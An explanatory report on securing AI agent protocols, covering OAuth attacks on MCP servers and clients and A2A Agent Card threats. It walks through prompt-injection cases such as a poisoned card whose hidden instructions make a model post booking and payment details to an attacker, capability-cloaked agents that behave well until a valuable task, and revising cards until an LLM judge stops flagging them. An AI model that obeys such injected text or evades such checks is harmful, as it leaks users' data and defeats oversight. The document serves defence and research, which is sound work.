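OAuth has four roles. The employee is the user, whose access is being delegated. The assistant's MCP client is the client, the program that requests permission to use that access. The authorization server is the login service, which checks who the employee is, asks for consent and issues an access token. The ticket server is the resource server, which holds the tickets and accepts the token. The ticketing vendor may run both servers or have another company run the authorization server.

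A token's scope lists the actions it permits, such as reading tickets but not answering them. Its audience is the service for which the authorization server issued it. Many tokens are signed JSON documents, and the one for the ticket server might contain:

```
{"iss": "https://login.tickets.example",
 "sub": "employee-2207",
 "client_id": "https://assistant.example/client.json",
 "aud": "https://mcp.tickets.example",
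 "scope": "tickets:read",
 "exp": 1791374400}
```

The fields give the issuer (the authorization server), the user, the client, the audience, the scope and the time when the token expires. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out how a client obtains one:

1. After the ticket server refuses a call without a token, the client uses login discovery to fetch the authorization server's metadata, which includes its login and token addresses.
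2. The client makes up a random secret and opens the login page in the employee's browser, sending along its client ID and a hash of the secret.
3. The employee logs in and approves. The authorization server sends the browser back to the client's redirect address with an authorization code, a value that works once.
4. The client sends the code and the secret to the token address and receives the access token.

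The secret is part of a technique called PKCE. Someone who intercepts only the code can't use it, because the authorization server also requires the secret that matches the hash. Zuplo's *OAuth 2.1 authentication for MCP servers* divides the exchange into 15 steps and marks a credential in only the two that contain the access token. The message in step 4 above should be handled as carefully as those two, since anyone who gets both the code and the secret may be able to obtain the token.

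### The credentials behind one call

Suppose the company keeps its customers' attachments with a separate storage firm, and the ticket server can fetch them. The employee approved this in a second login, at the storage firm. When the assistant asks for the invoice that Harrow Bikes attached to its ticket, three credentials are in use:

| Step | Credential | Who issued it | Whose authority it carries |
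|---|---|---|---|
| Employee to host | Login session | The company's own login service | The employee's |
| Host to ticket server | Access token for the ticket server | The ticketing vendor's authorization server | The employee's, through the assistant |
| Ticket server to storage service | Access token for the storage service | The storage firm's authorization server | The employee's, through the ticket server |

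The host adds the token when it sends the request, so the token never needs to be in the model's context. The specification requires every HTTP request to include the token in a header and forbids putting it in the web address.

Local servers don't use this login. The repository server takes its credentials from its environment, for example an access key the employee saved in a settings file. Such a key may work for months and permit everything the employee can do. Authorization is also optional in MCP, so a remote server can follow the protocol and still accept requests from anyone.

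### The confused deputy attack on a proxy

In the last step of the table, the ticket server is itself an OAuth client, using the employee's access to the storage service. Model Context Protocol calls a server like this an MCP proxy server, and describes an attack that makes it use that access for a stranger. Four conditions have to hold together:

- The ticket server uses one fixed client ID with the storage firm, whichever MCP client it is serving.
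- It lets any MCP client register automatically and gives each one a client ID.
- After the first approval, the storage firm's login service leaves a cookie in the employee's browser that records consent for the ticket server.
- The ticket server doesn't ask the employee to approve each MCP client before it forwards a login to the storage firm.

The attack then runs as follows:

1. The employee connects the assistant normally and approves the ticket server at the storage firm, which sets the cookie.
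2. The attacker registers a client with the ticket server and gives a redirect address on the attacker's own machine.
3. The attacker sends the employee a link that starts a login for this client.
4. The employee clicks the link. The ticket server forwards the browser to the storage firm under its usual client ID, and the storage firm finds the cookie and skips its consent screen.
5. The browser returns to the ticket server, which issues an authorization code for the attacker's client and sends it to the attacker's redirect address.
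6. The attacker exchanges the code for a token to the ticket server, and can now reach the employee's files through it.

The storage firm's decision in step 4 is reasonable, because the employee did approve the ticket server. The firm cannot see which MCP client is behind the request. PKCE doesn't help, since the attacker started this login and holds the matching secret. Not every login service skips the consent screen, and Obsidian Security's *When MCP Meets OAuth* notes that services handle remembered consent differently.

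Per-client consent interrupts the attack between steps 3 and 4. The ticket server keeps a list of the client IDs each user has approved and checks it before forwarding anyone to the storage firm. The attacker's client isn't on the list, so the employee sees a page with the client's name, the permissions it requests and its redirect address. The address is the more useful clue because the attacker chose the name. Cloudflare's *Securing MCP servers* also requires the page to show which host will receive the tokens, resist forgery and prevent other sites from embedding it. An employee who approves everything could still let the attacker in, but the attack can no longer proceed without the employee being asked.

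FastMCP, a Python library for building MCP servers, had this flaw. GitLab's *FastMCP Auth Integration Allows for Confused Deputy Account Takeover* (2025) reports that Microsoft's login service, Entra ID, doesn't support automatic registration, so the FastMCP server acted as the authorization server itself but still used a single client ID with Entra ID. According to the advisory republished by CIRCL, Luxembourg's incident response centre, one click on a link gave the attacker access under the victim's account, with no prompt.

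Another FastMCP flaw shows that a consent page protects users only if the server ties the consent to the browser that gave it. The security company Mondoo describes how an attacker could approve a malicious client in their own browser, then copy the GitHub address that FastMCP sent the browser to next. When a victim opened that address, GitHub skipped its own consent screen because the victim had used the server before. According to the vulnerability database GCVE, FastMCP then issued a code to the attacker's client without checking that the victim's browser had given consent. The official guidance requires the server to store a random, single-use value tied to the user's browser after the user approves, and to check it when the browser comes back. A victim's browser would fail this check because it wouldn't have the value.

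### Token passthrough

MCP forbids token passthrough, in which a server forwards a client's token to another service without checking that the token's audience is the server itself. The ticket server therefore may not accept a storage token from the assistant and forward it, even though this would be simpler for its developers.

If a thief finds a storage token in a log file, a ticket server that forwards any token gives the thief another way to reach the storage service, perhaps around limits that the storage firm applies to direct requests. The storage firm's logs may then show the wrong source for the requests, and the ticket server may be unable to tell the thief's client from the assistant, so investigators would have trouble working out what happened.

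A token that several services accept also lets a malicious server among them gain access to the others. If the currency converter required a login and received a token that also worked at the ticket server, the converter's author could use it to read the company's tickets.

Audience checks prevent both. The client sends the ticket server's address in the `resource` parameter when it requests a login and again when it collects the token. The authorization server records that address as the token's audience. The ticket server rejects any token with a different audience, including the thief's storage token and a token for the converter. To fetch an attachment, the ticket server uses a separate token issued by the storage firm's authorization server.

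This only works fully if the authorization server supports `resource`, according to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026). Clients must send the parameter anyway, but an older authorization server may ignore it. The MCP server must then confirm in another way that the token was meant for it, or reject the token. An audience check also can't detect a thief using a stolen token that was issued for the ticket server, which is one reason the specification recommends short-lived tokens.

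### Mix-up attacks

Audience checks protect a token once it has been issued, but before that, a mix-up attack can make the client send its authorization code to the wrong authorization server. Duende Software (2026), which makes login software, explains that the attack requires a client that works with several authorization servers, one of them controlled by the attacker. MCP clients often work with several, since an assistant with ten remote servers may well use ten different authorization servers.

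Suppose the converter's author runs a login service of their own:

1. The assistant starts a login with the converter's service.
2. That service redirects the employee's browser to the ticketing vendor's login page, using the assistant's client ID.
3. The employee approves on the genuine page, and the vendor's service returns a code to the assistant.
4. The assistant treats the code as a reply from the converter's service, and sends it there with the PKCE secret.
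5. The converter's author redeems both with the ticketing vendor and receives a token for the company's tickets.

The login company WorkOS traces the problem to the standard OAuth reply, which doesn't identify its sender. PKCE doesn't help when the client sends the secret to the attacker. The `resource` parameter doesn't help either if the attacker's service can change the request before it reaches the honest service.

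The July 2026 revision addresses this with issuer validation. The authorization server includes its own identifier, `iss`, in its reply. The client records the issuer it expects before it opens the browser, and compares the two values before it sends the code anywhere. They must match character for character. In the example, the client expected the identifier of the converter's service but received the ticketing vendor's, so it discards the reply.

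The employee is still unprotected if the ticketing vendor's login service doesn't send `iss`. The client must reject a reply that lacks `iss` if the authorization server has announced that it sends it, but otherwise the client goes ahead. The Model Context Protocol specification recommends sending `iss` but doesn't yet require it. According to the specification, a later revision is expected to make it compulsory.

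The revision also requires a client to store each client ID and secret under the authorization server that issued them, and never use them with another. If the ticket server announces a new authorization server, the assistant has to register again instead of sending its existing credentials there. This protects those credentials if an intruder has taken over the ticket server and made the announcement.

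### Client metadata documents

Client metadata documents replace dynamic client registration as the preferred way for a client to identify itself. In the older method, a client sends its details to the authorization server and receives a new client ID. With a metadata document, the client ID is a web address, such as `https://assistant.example/client.json`. The authorization server fetches the document from that address and checks the login request against the client name and redirect addresses it lists. Only someone who controls assistant.example can change the document.

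Model Context Protocol (2025) already recommended these documents in November 2025 for clients and servers with no earlier relationship. July's revision deprecated dynamic registration, which will keep working for authorization servers that can't read the documents. Model Context Protocol also considered giving each client a separate redirect address for every issuer, which would reveal a mix-up, but a fixed document can't list issuers the client hasn't yet encountered.

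A metadata document proves control of a domain, but it doesn't prove which desktop program is using it. The assistant on the employee's laptop receives its authorization code at a `localhost` address, which is on the same machine. Another program on the laptop can present the assistant's metadata address as its own, listen on a local port and receive the code when the employee approves. The consent page would show the assistant's real name. Under the guidance, authorization servers should show extra warnings for `localhost` addresses. They also need protection against server-side request forgery (SSRF), since they now fetch addresses that strangers supply.

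The documents don't remove the need for per-client consent on a proxy either. An attacker can host a document on their own domain, and a ticket server that accepts any client would treat it as valid.

### A rule that existed and code that missed it

New login rules only help once developers apply them. Dhamsania (2026), in *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, warns that older servers may not have kept up. Clients lag too. On 31 July, Zuplo's *MCP Python SDK 2.0.0* reported that, of the clients it compared, only that version of the official Python development kit had issuer validation. Zuplo's *MCP Python SDK 1.29.0* found none in the older line. Two months later, the kit's maintainers disclosed that both versions could be made to leak login credentials.

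The Hacker News' *Official MCP Python SDK Flaw Can Let Malicious Servers Steal OAuth Credentials* (2026), citing the maintainers' advisory, reports that a malicious MCP server could make a client built with the SDK send the attacker its client secret, authorization code and PKCE secret. The server could name the attacker's login service, or it could supply metadata that named the real service and login page but sent the client to the attacker's address to collect tokens. In the second case, the employee would approve the login on a genuine page and have no reason for suspicion.

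The second method may explain why version 2.0.0 could validate issuers and still be vulnerable. The false metadata names the real service as the issuer, and the real service puts the same name in its reply. Because the names match, the client sends the code to the attacker's address. According to the Model Context Protocol, comparing issuers gives no protection if the expected value came from an unvalidated source.

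OAuth's metadata standard already required the missing check, in which a client confirms that the issuer named in the metadata is the one whose metadata it set out to fetch. Model Context Protocol describes its own rule as restating that requirement. The researcher felixbillieres had also described a closely matching weakness in the kit before the September advisory. The security company Cycode, which reported the flaw behind that advisory, showed in a test that an attacker could exchange the stolen credentials for a working token.

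The flaw affected versions 1.9.1 to 1.29.1 and 2.0.0 to 2.1.1. The maintainers rated it 7.5 out of 10 for programs that log in without a person present and 6.5 where someone has to start the login. Versions 1.30.0 and 2.2.0 contain the fix, but the advisory warns that for two of the kit's login components "upgrading changes nothing until you also pass issuer=". The developer has to name the authorization server the credentials belong to, so that the kit can stop the login if the MCP server directs it to a different one. Version 1.30.0 issues a warning about this requirement, but Python hides warnings of that type by default, so many developers will probably miss it.

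One of those two components uses a private key instead of a shared secret. The client sends only a signed statement of its identity, never the key, but an attacker can still misuse that statement. IETF's *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security BCP* (2026), a draft from the body that maintains OAuth, describes an attacker who runs an authorization server and lists an honest server's token address in its metadata. The client signs a statement addressed to the honest server but sends it to the attacker, who can then log in to the honest server as the client. The attack requires the client to use the same ID and key with both servers.

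### What replaced sessions

Servers often need to remember what a user was doing between calls. Before July 2026 they could use MCP's session identifiers for this, which were never meant to prove who was calling. OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3482* (2026) records that the Python SDK's HTTP servers matched a request to a session by its identifier, without checking that the caller had created the session. Anyone who learned the identifier could send requests into another user's session.

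The identifiers were random, so an attacker had to find one in a log or in network traffic, as Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-60667* explains. Version 1.27.2 fixed the flaw by recording who created each session. The kit's experimental support for long-running tasks had a similar flaw that let any connected client read or cancel other clients' tasks, according to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-3481* (2026).

The July revision removed sessions, but a developer can make the same mistake with a state handle, an identifier that a server returns for the model to pass back later. Suppose the ticket server saves a draft reply and returns the handle `draft-5821`. A user at another company guesses `draft-5820` and asks the server to open it. If the server checks only that the draft exists, that user can read someone else's draft.

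A random handle is harder to guess but can still leak, so the Model Context Protocol forbids servers from treating possession of a handle as authentication. The server should store each draft under both the handle and the user's identity from the verified token, so that a stolen handle doesn't work with another user's token.

Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that handles are especially exposed because they are text in the model's conversation, where an attacker can use injected instructions to read or replace them. The title overstates the risk for a server that checks ownership, because a handle is not a credential there. But replacement is still a risk with that check. If the employee has two drafts open, hidden text in a ticket could lead the model to send the wrong one, and the check would pass because the employee owns both.

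The second replacement for sessions is `requestState`. A server that pauses a call to ask the user a question can store its progress in this value, which the client returns with the answer. In an example published by Model Context Protocol, the server asks the user to confirm deleting three files. The `requestState` contains a step number and the names of the three files, encoded in Base64, which looks scrambled but can be decoded by anyone.

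If a real server worked this way and trusted the value it got back, a hostile client could replace the file names after the user had confirmed. Someone who stole the value could also try to continue the operation from another account. The server can detect changes by signing the value with a key that only its own instances hold. A stolen value still has a valid signature, so the signed text should also include the user, the original call and an expiry time. If the contents are confidential, the server must also encrypt them.

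### A valid token doesn't show who wanted the call

Suppose the company and its vendors apply all these rules correctly. The employee asks for a summary of the Harrow Bikes ticket, and a hidden paragraph in it leads the model to search for another customer's tickets too. The host attaches the employee's token to both calls. The token's issuer, audience, scope and expiry are correct, so the ticket server answers both. The token has no field for the reason behind a call, and adding one wouldn't help, because the authorization server issued the token before the employee opened the ticket.

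Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening* makes a related criticism of the July changes. Tigera, which sells security software, considers them worthwhile but points out that they strengthen how a client proves itself to a server. Decisions about individual requests, the agent's own identity and the audit trail are still left to whoever deploys MCP. (When several agents pass a task along, even the user's identity can get lost.)

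Narrow scopes limit what an injected instruction can do with the token. The assistant could start with permission only to read tickets. The first time it tries to send a reply, the ticket server rejects the request and specifies the missing scope, and the assistant asks the employee to approve a new token. An employee who had asked only for a summary might wonder why the assistant is trying to send a reply.

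That warning appears only once, because clients are supposed to keep the scopes they already have when they request new ones. If the employee approves replies in the morning, a malicious ticket in the afternoon can trigger a reply under the same permission without a new screen. Clients may also request too many scopes at the start. When a server doesn't specify which scopes a call needs, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. This is a sensible default for a general-purpose client, which can't determine what each scope means, but it makes it important for servers to keep that list short.

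Scopes are also coarse. `tickets:read` covers every ticket the employee can open, including those of customers unrelated to the current task. The ticket server can apply finer rules of its own, and under the guidance, relying on the token's scopes alone is a mistake.

**Enterprise-Managed Authorization** is an optional MCP extension that moves the decision about access from the employee to the company. It uses the company's identity provider, the service through which employees log in to all their work applications:

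1. The employee logs in to the assistant through the identity provider.
2. The assistant asks the identity provider for access to the ticket server. The provider checks the company's policy for this employee, this application and this server, and returns a short-lived signed statement addressed to the ticketing vendor's authorization server.
3. The assistant presents the statement to that authorization server, which trusts the identity provider and issues an ordinary access token.

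Employees no longer have to judge a separate consent screen for each server, and an administrator can withdraw access in one place. The currency converter couldn't obtain a token this way unless the company had approved it. However, the Model Context Protocol's authorization extensions are optional for developers, so the method works only where the assistant, the identity provider and the vendor's authorization server all support it. Employees can also still connect a server that needs no login, unless the host blocks such servers.

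The company's policy applies when the assistant obtains a token, before the assistant reads any tickets. If the policy lets support staff answer customers through the assistant, it also permits a reply that the model writes by following instructions in a malicious ticket.

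## Can an agent trust what another agent says about itself?

Before the company assistant can hand a refund to the billing agent, it has to find the agent, learn where to send requests and decide whether the agent is right for the job. It gets the information for all three steps from the Agent Card, which the payments firm writes itself.

### How a client finds and reads a card

The fixed path for a card is `/.well-known/agent-card.json`. (The Agentic AI Foundation notes that the file's name was `agent.json` until 30 July 2025, so older guides give the wrong path.) The protocol doesn't define how a client learns which websites to check. An employee may supply the address, a developer may put it in the assistant's settings, or the assistant may search a catalogue of agents. A shortened card for the billing agent might look like this:

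```
{"name": "Billing agent",
 "description": "Investigates disputed charges and prepares refunds.",
 "supportedInterfaces": [
   {"url": "https://agent.payments.example/a2a",
    "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC", "protocolVersion": "1.0"}],
 "skills": [
   {"id": "refund", "name": "Prepare refund",
    "description": "Checks a charge against the ledger.",
    "tags": ["billing"],
    "examples": ["Was order 5512 charged twice?"]}]}
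```

*We Have All the Cards* (Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales, 2026) counts 14 fields in version 1.0 of the card, eight of them required. Four fields contain free text: the name, description, skills and provider details. The host copies this text into the model's context along with the employee's request, and the model decides whether to use the agent. Ghumare points out that A2A does not define what skills mean, so either a model must match tasks to agents or the developer must write a routing table by hand.

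The risk therefore begins before the assistant sends the billing agent anything. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* (2026) demonstrates this with a hotel booking. The host first fetched and stored the agent cards of all its remote agents. A user then submitted a name, travel dates and payment card details, and the host built a prompt from the request, the stored agent cards and a list of tools. One agent card's description contained hidden instructions, and the model followed them and posted all the booking details to the attacker's address before delegating the booking as normal.

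The host in this demonstration gave its model a tool that could post data to any address. Without that tool, the attack would have needed another way to send data out. Keysight, which sells a product that simulates the attack, reports no success rate. But because the prompt contained every stored card, a poisoned card might work even if the model chose a different agent, much as a poisoned tool description can work even if the model never calls that tool.

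### Who published the card, has anyone altered it, and is it true?

A client that receives the billing agent's card needs to know whether the payments firm published it, whether someone has changed it since, and whether the agent can do what the card describes. An attacker may target any of these. In April 2025, *Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* described Agent Card spoofing, in which an attacker publishes a forged card on their own domain to capture tasks and data. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also describes the use of lookalike names and misspellings. A forger can also copy a trusted card and change only the address that receives the tasks.

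Card signatures can expose many of these forgeries. Under version 1.0, signing works as follows:

1. The payments firm puts the card into a standard form, with a fixed order of fields and fixed spacing, so that the same card always produces the same text.
2. It signs that text with a private key and attaches the signature, which also identifies the key and can give an address for the matching public key.
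3. The client rebuilds the standard form, obtains the public key and checks the signature.

Even a legitimate edit to a card after signing makes the signature check fail, so the documentation for AG2, a library for building agents, warns developers to finish editing a card before signing it. AG2 can also check every card the client receives, including the fuller "extended" card that some agents give only to logged-in clients.

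A valid signature proves that someone with a certain private key signed this exact card. To confirm that the signer is the payments firm, the client needs to know that the matching public key belongs to the firm, for example because the firm supplied it when the two companies agreed their contract. If the client fetches the public key from whatever address the signature gives, a forger can sign a fake card, link to their own public key, and pass the check.

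Signing is optional, and according to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, the specification only recommends that clients verify signatures. An intruder on the payments firm's web server could therefore replace the card and delete the signature, and a client that accepts unsigned cards would accept the replacement. To prevent this, the client has to keep a record that this firm signs its cards and reject unsigned ones. The firm also has to keep its private key off the web server, or the intruder can sign the replacement.

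As with signed tool definitions, none of this shows that the card is accurate. The payments firm can sign a description of a skill its agent doesn't have.

### What happens when a model has to judge from the text

*A2ASecBench* (Li, Chu et al., 2026) tested whether models can recognise a genuine agent card by reading it. Each test offered eleven cards, one genuine and ten altered copies, all generated by a language model. The attack succeeded if the model failed to pick the genuine card. The models tested included Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o, Claude 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4. The attack's average success rate was about 82% in each of three settings (travel, healthcare and finance).

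A model picking at random would fail 91% of the time, and these models did only slightly better because the text gave them little useful information. A newer model might notice clumsier alterations, but it still couldn't tell from an address alone who owns the server behind it. The result is better evidence that clients need signatures or a trusted list than that these models were weak.

The benchmark's other card attack is capability cloaking, in which an agent's card lists only harmless functions while the software behind it has others. Li and colleagues added one such agent to a sample system from the A2A project, in which a host coordinates three remote agents. The system never detected the mismatch, so the attack scored 100% in all three settings. The system's score on ordinary tasks fell from 0.853 to 0.682 in travel, from 0.872 to 0.595 in healthcare and from 0.962 to 0.749 in finance.

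The falls in task scores are more informative than the 100%. Sample programs are meant to teach developers the protocol, and this one doesn't appear to compare an agent's behaviour with its card, so it couldn't detect a mismatch. The lower scores show that an agent with an acceptable card can considerably damage the work around it.

In a 2026 conference paper, Deshmukh, Rajurkar and Mamidwar reported a card-poisoning experiment in a controlled testbed. Manipulated cards redirected clients to attacker-controlled addresses, and the researchers also compared ways of detecting such cards. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues summarise the experiment without giving its success rates, so their account is evidence that the attack can work, but not of how often it does.

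### 310 cards from 36.1 million domains

To find out what real cards contain, Guirao Aguilera and colleagues requested one from each of 36.1 million registered domains in the March 2026 index of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. They found 310 valid cards, or about one for every 116,000 domains.

The number of A2A agents in use must be higher than 310, because the search couldn't reach agents on private networks and probably missed those on subdomains such as `agent.payments.example`. The validator also required all eight fields from version 1.0, so it may have rejected some cards in the older format. Still, 310 is small for a protocol with more than 150 supporting organisations, and it fits the impression that few companies yet offer their agents to strangers.

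Two annotators then read every card independently and labelled it benign, suspicious or malicious. They agreed on 300 of the 310 cards. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.804, where 1 is perfect agreement. All ten disagreements were between benign and suspicious, and the annotators settled them by discussion. The final labels were 282 benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious.

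The malicious card advertises a cryptocurrency agent called Einstein. Its marketing text includes a statement that, when someone recommends tools of this kind, "Einstein should be the top recommendation". This is meant to influence the client's model, but it is much closer to aggressive advertising than to theft. The annotators judged only the text, so the 282 benign labels don't show that those agents behave well. Within these limits, the census found almost no hostile cards, perhaps because there are so few clients to attack.

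### Ten ways to write a misleading card

Guirao Aguilera and colleagues divide card attacks into three groups according to their purpose.

| Purpose | Attack | What the card contains |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulate selection | Indirect injection | A direct instruction to the client's model |
| | Ranking manipulation | Boasts, unsupported figures or comparisons with rivals |
| | Evaluator manipulation | An instruction to a security checker to approve the card |
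| Misrepresent capabilities | Skill deception | Skills that are exaggerated or differ from what the agent does |
| | Skill chaining | Skills that look harmless separately but are dangerous together |
| | Out-of-context skills | Skills that don't fit the agent's purpose, such as a weather agent that trades cryptocurrency |
| Evade detection | Unicode tricks | Lookalike characters or other encodings that disguise an instruction |
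| | Context pollution | A large amount of harmless text around an instruction |
| | URL pivot | An address that leads somewhere other than it seems to |
| | Metadata gaps | Missing or contradictory details that make checking harder |

Attacks on selection have a commercial use. SpiderLabs, the research team of the security company LevelBlue, built a proof of concept that used a false card written to win every task. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues report that eight of the ten attack types also apply directly to MCP tool descriptions.

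Honest companies also publish boastful agent cards, just as they publish persuasive tool descriptions, and a missing detail is usually an oversight. A checker will reject many legitimate agents if it treats every boast or missing detail as an attack, but it will miss cards like Einstein's if it ignores them.

### A layered validator

SECCARD is a validator that checks an agent's card before the client's model reads it. Its first layer rejects any card missing one of the eight required fields. The second layer examines the card's text in two ways.

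One part of that layer uses fixed rules. It converts lookalike characters into ordinary letters, then searches for signs such as commands, superlatives, requests for credentials, internal network addresses and invisible characters. Each sign adds points. A card with 3 to 7 points is labeled suspicious, and one with 8 or more is labeled malicious. Because this part doesn't use a language model, it won't follow hidden instructions to approve the card.

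The other part is a language model acting as a judge. It receives the card enclosed in markers that identify the text as untrusted, and returns one of the three labels. The judge has no tools and no memory, so a deceptive card can cause it to return the wrong label but can't make it leak data or call another agent.

To limit costs, the judge receives at most 6 KB of the card's text, which is enough for more than 95% of the 310 cards. An attacker could put an instruction beyond that limit, where the client's model might read it but the judge would not. The rule for unusually long descriptions may catch some of these cards. SECCARD lets each company decide how to combine the rules' result with the judge's, and the detection rates the paper reports are for the judge alone.

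For the main test, the researchers picked 60 benign cards from the census and made ten altered versions of each, one for each attack type. The best judge, GPT-5.5, caught 97.0% of the 600 altered cards (its recall) and wrongly flagged one of the 60 originals, a false-positive rate of 1.7%.

They also had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 260 entirely synthetic hostile cards. Recall on these ranged from 25.8% to 92.3% across nine judges. This set had no benign cards, so it can't measure false positives, but the researchers ran the same judges on the 282 benign cards from the census.

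| Judge | Recall, altered real cards | Recall, synthetic cards | False positives, 282 benign cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 92.3% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 92.3% | 86.5% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 25.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.0% | 81.9% | 45.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 86.3% | 73.8% | 17.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 68.8% | 70.8% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.2% | 63.5% | 44.0% |
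| Phi-4 14B | 56.8% | 42.7% | 46.5% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 33.7% | 25.8% | 14.9% |

A model that resists prompt injection well isn't necessarily a good judge of cards. Claude Opus 4.8 was much harder to trick than GPT-5.5 in Gray Swan's tests, but here it flagged a quarter of the benign cards. All nine judges had the same prompt, and Opus might have been less strict with a different one. The judges also differed in which types of attack they caught. On the altered real cards, GPT-5.5 caught every case of ranking manipulation, whereas Phi-4 caught 17%.

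The 1.7% figure for GPT-5.5 is probably too low, and 5.0% is the safer estimate. One false alarm in 60 cards is compatible with a true rate from almost zero to about 9%. Every judge also had a lower false-positive rate on the 60 originals than on the full 282, and some of the gaps are very large. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 5.0% of the 60 but 25.9% of the 282. A random sample should rarely differ by that much, so the 60 cards may have been unusually easy, or the two tests may have differed in a way the paper doesn't describe.

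Recall may also be lower against a real attacker. The test used a fixed set of altered cards, but an attacker can run a public model such as GPT-5.5 on a draft card and revise the card until the model no longer flags it.

### What a flag is worth

Even with the more favourable figures, most flagged cards would be honest if malicious ones are rare. Suppose a directory holds 10,000 cards and 1 in 100 is malicious. At 97.0% recall, the judge flags 97 of the 100 malicious cards. At a 1.7% false-positive rate, it also flags about 168 of the 9,900 honest ones, so about 37% of flagged cards are malicious (97 ÷ (97 + 168)). At the 5.0% rate, it flags 495 honest cards and the malicious share drops to about 16%.

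The share of flagged cards that are actually bad depends heavily on how common bad cards are. In the census, annotators considered 28 of 310 cards suspicious or malicious. GPT-5.5 flagged 39 cards, and the annotators agreed on 25 of them, or 64%. That is much higher than 16%, although the false-positive rate is the same.

Automatic rejection can still make sense at 37%. It would exclude only 1.7% of the honest agents, and an assistant that needs any one of fifty currency converters loses almost nothing by skipping a flagged one. The billing agent is different because the company has a contract with that particular firm. If the firm's marketing department adds a boast to the card and the judge flags it, automatic rejection stops every refund until an employee notices. For a known partner, the host should hold the new card for review and keep using the last approved version, unless the change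 suggests an intruder has taken over the firm's website.

A flag is also too weak to justify putting a company on a shared blocklist, since at these rates a flagged company is probably honest. A card that passes is more reassuring, because only three of the 9,735 unflagged cards in the first calculation are malicious. This assumes that attackers write cards like those in the test.

### Registries, identities, attestation and trials

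A curated registry limits a client to agents that someone has reviewed. A2A has no standard registry, as Ghumare notes, so a company has to build one or rely on someone else's. The safest version for the company assistant is a short internal list, with the payments firm's domain and signing key recorded when the two firms sign their contract. This largely solves the lookalike problem, but the assistant can't find useful agents that nobody has reviewed. A public registry offers more choice, but its protection depends on how carefully the operator checks each entry and whether it checks again after a change. Capability cloaking can defeat even a careful review of the card, because the card contains nothing wrong.

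Workload identity addresses impersonation among a company's own agents. Red Hat's *Who's really calling?* compares an Agent Card to a business card, since anyone can print one that says they're a doctor. It gives the example of a hostile program in a company's cluster of machines publishing a card as the payment processor. With workload identity, the platform that starts each program also gives it a credential based on what the program is. A hostile program that copied the payment processor's card would still be unable to present the processor's credential.

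This fits A2A fairly easily because agents already identify themselves in the web connection, as Red Hat (2025) notes. It is harder between companies, because the assistant's employer would have to trust the payments firm's system for issuing credentials. Even then, the credential would confirm which program answered, but not how well it does its job.

Attestation of skills means that someone other than the agent's operator vouches for a claim in the card. A financial regulator could sign a statement that the payments firm is licensed to handle refunds, or an auditor could sign one that the agent passed certain tests. Li and colleagues recommend this kind of attestation for A2A but don't test it. An early proposal on the IETF's site would issue Agent Cards as signed credentials. An agent could disclose selected parts of its credential and would have to prove that it holds the corresponding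 key.

Attestation works best for facts that an outsider can check and that rarely change, such as a licence. It is weaker for an agent's abilities. A2A lets the payments firm keep its agent's workings private, so the client can't confirm that the agent hasn't changed since the auditor tested it. An attestation is also only as reliable as the person who signs it, so the client needs a list of auditors it trusts.

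Trial tasks test an agent's ability more directly. The company could send the billing agent an invented account with one duplicate charge and check whether it finds the duplicate. Several such trials would expose an agent that can't do the work. The trials should use invented data because the company doesn't yet trust the agent with a real customer's records.

A reputation record extends the same idea over time by collecting the results of real tasks from many clients. It takes time to build, which puts new agents at a disadvantage, and a dishonest operator could inflate it with tasks from accounts it controls. An agent that expects checks can also behave well until a valuable task arrives. Some of the cloaked agents that Li and colleagues describe have harmful functions that run only under certain conditions, and a trial that doesn't meet those conditions wouldn't reveal them.

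## What can go wrong after a task is handed to another agent?

Suppose the billing agent's card is genuine and accurate, and the company assistant gives that agent the Harrow Bikes refund task. Because of A2A's opaque execution, the assistant can see the messages and the result but not how the billing agent does the work.

The design protects the payments firm's secrets and, as Li and colleagues point out, lets the firm redesign its agent without disrupting its clients. But the client can't tell whether the agent that handled a refund also copied the customer's file.

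### A2ABREAK

A2ABREAK (Lotfi et al., September 2026) examines whether an attacker could do harm while obeying every rule in the A2A 1.0 specification. The attacker logs in properly, sends only valid messages and turns on all the optional safeguards, including signed Agent Cards. Any attack that still works comes from a gap in the specification, so software that follows it perfectly can still be vulnerable.

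A2ABREAK first turned the specification's prose into a map of possible steps. Language models read the text twice, once for definitions and once for rules containing words such as "must" or "should". Merging the results and checking them against the specification left 929 statements. Most only describe data formats, but 283 describe how an exchange moves between states, such as from "submitted" to "working". Removing duplicates reduced these to 37 states and 76 transitions. A model then searched the map for weak points, such as a transition with no permission check, and each proposed attack was checked for any rule that would block it.

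Five runs produced 17 candidates. The automated check rejected one, and the researchers reviewed the other 16 by hand. They confirmed 11, removed one duplicate and rejected four that existing rules already prevented. The 73.3% precision is 11 out of 15, so about one in four distinct candidates that passed the automated check wasn't a real weakness. The paper also reports an F1 score of 84.6%, which combines precision with recall, the share of all real weaknesses that the method found. That score requires 100% recall, but nobody knows how many weaknesses the specification contains.

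For comparison, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the specification without the map and asked it for attacks. In two runs it proposed nine, and all failed, mostly because they included steps that the specification forbids. The map probably explains much of the difference, because it attaches each condition to the step it controls, while in the specification the rule that blocks an attack may be many pages away from the passage that suggests it. But A2ABREAK also divided the work into smaller tasks and consulted the specification again to confirm each gap, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of these measures from the map's.

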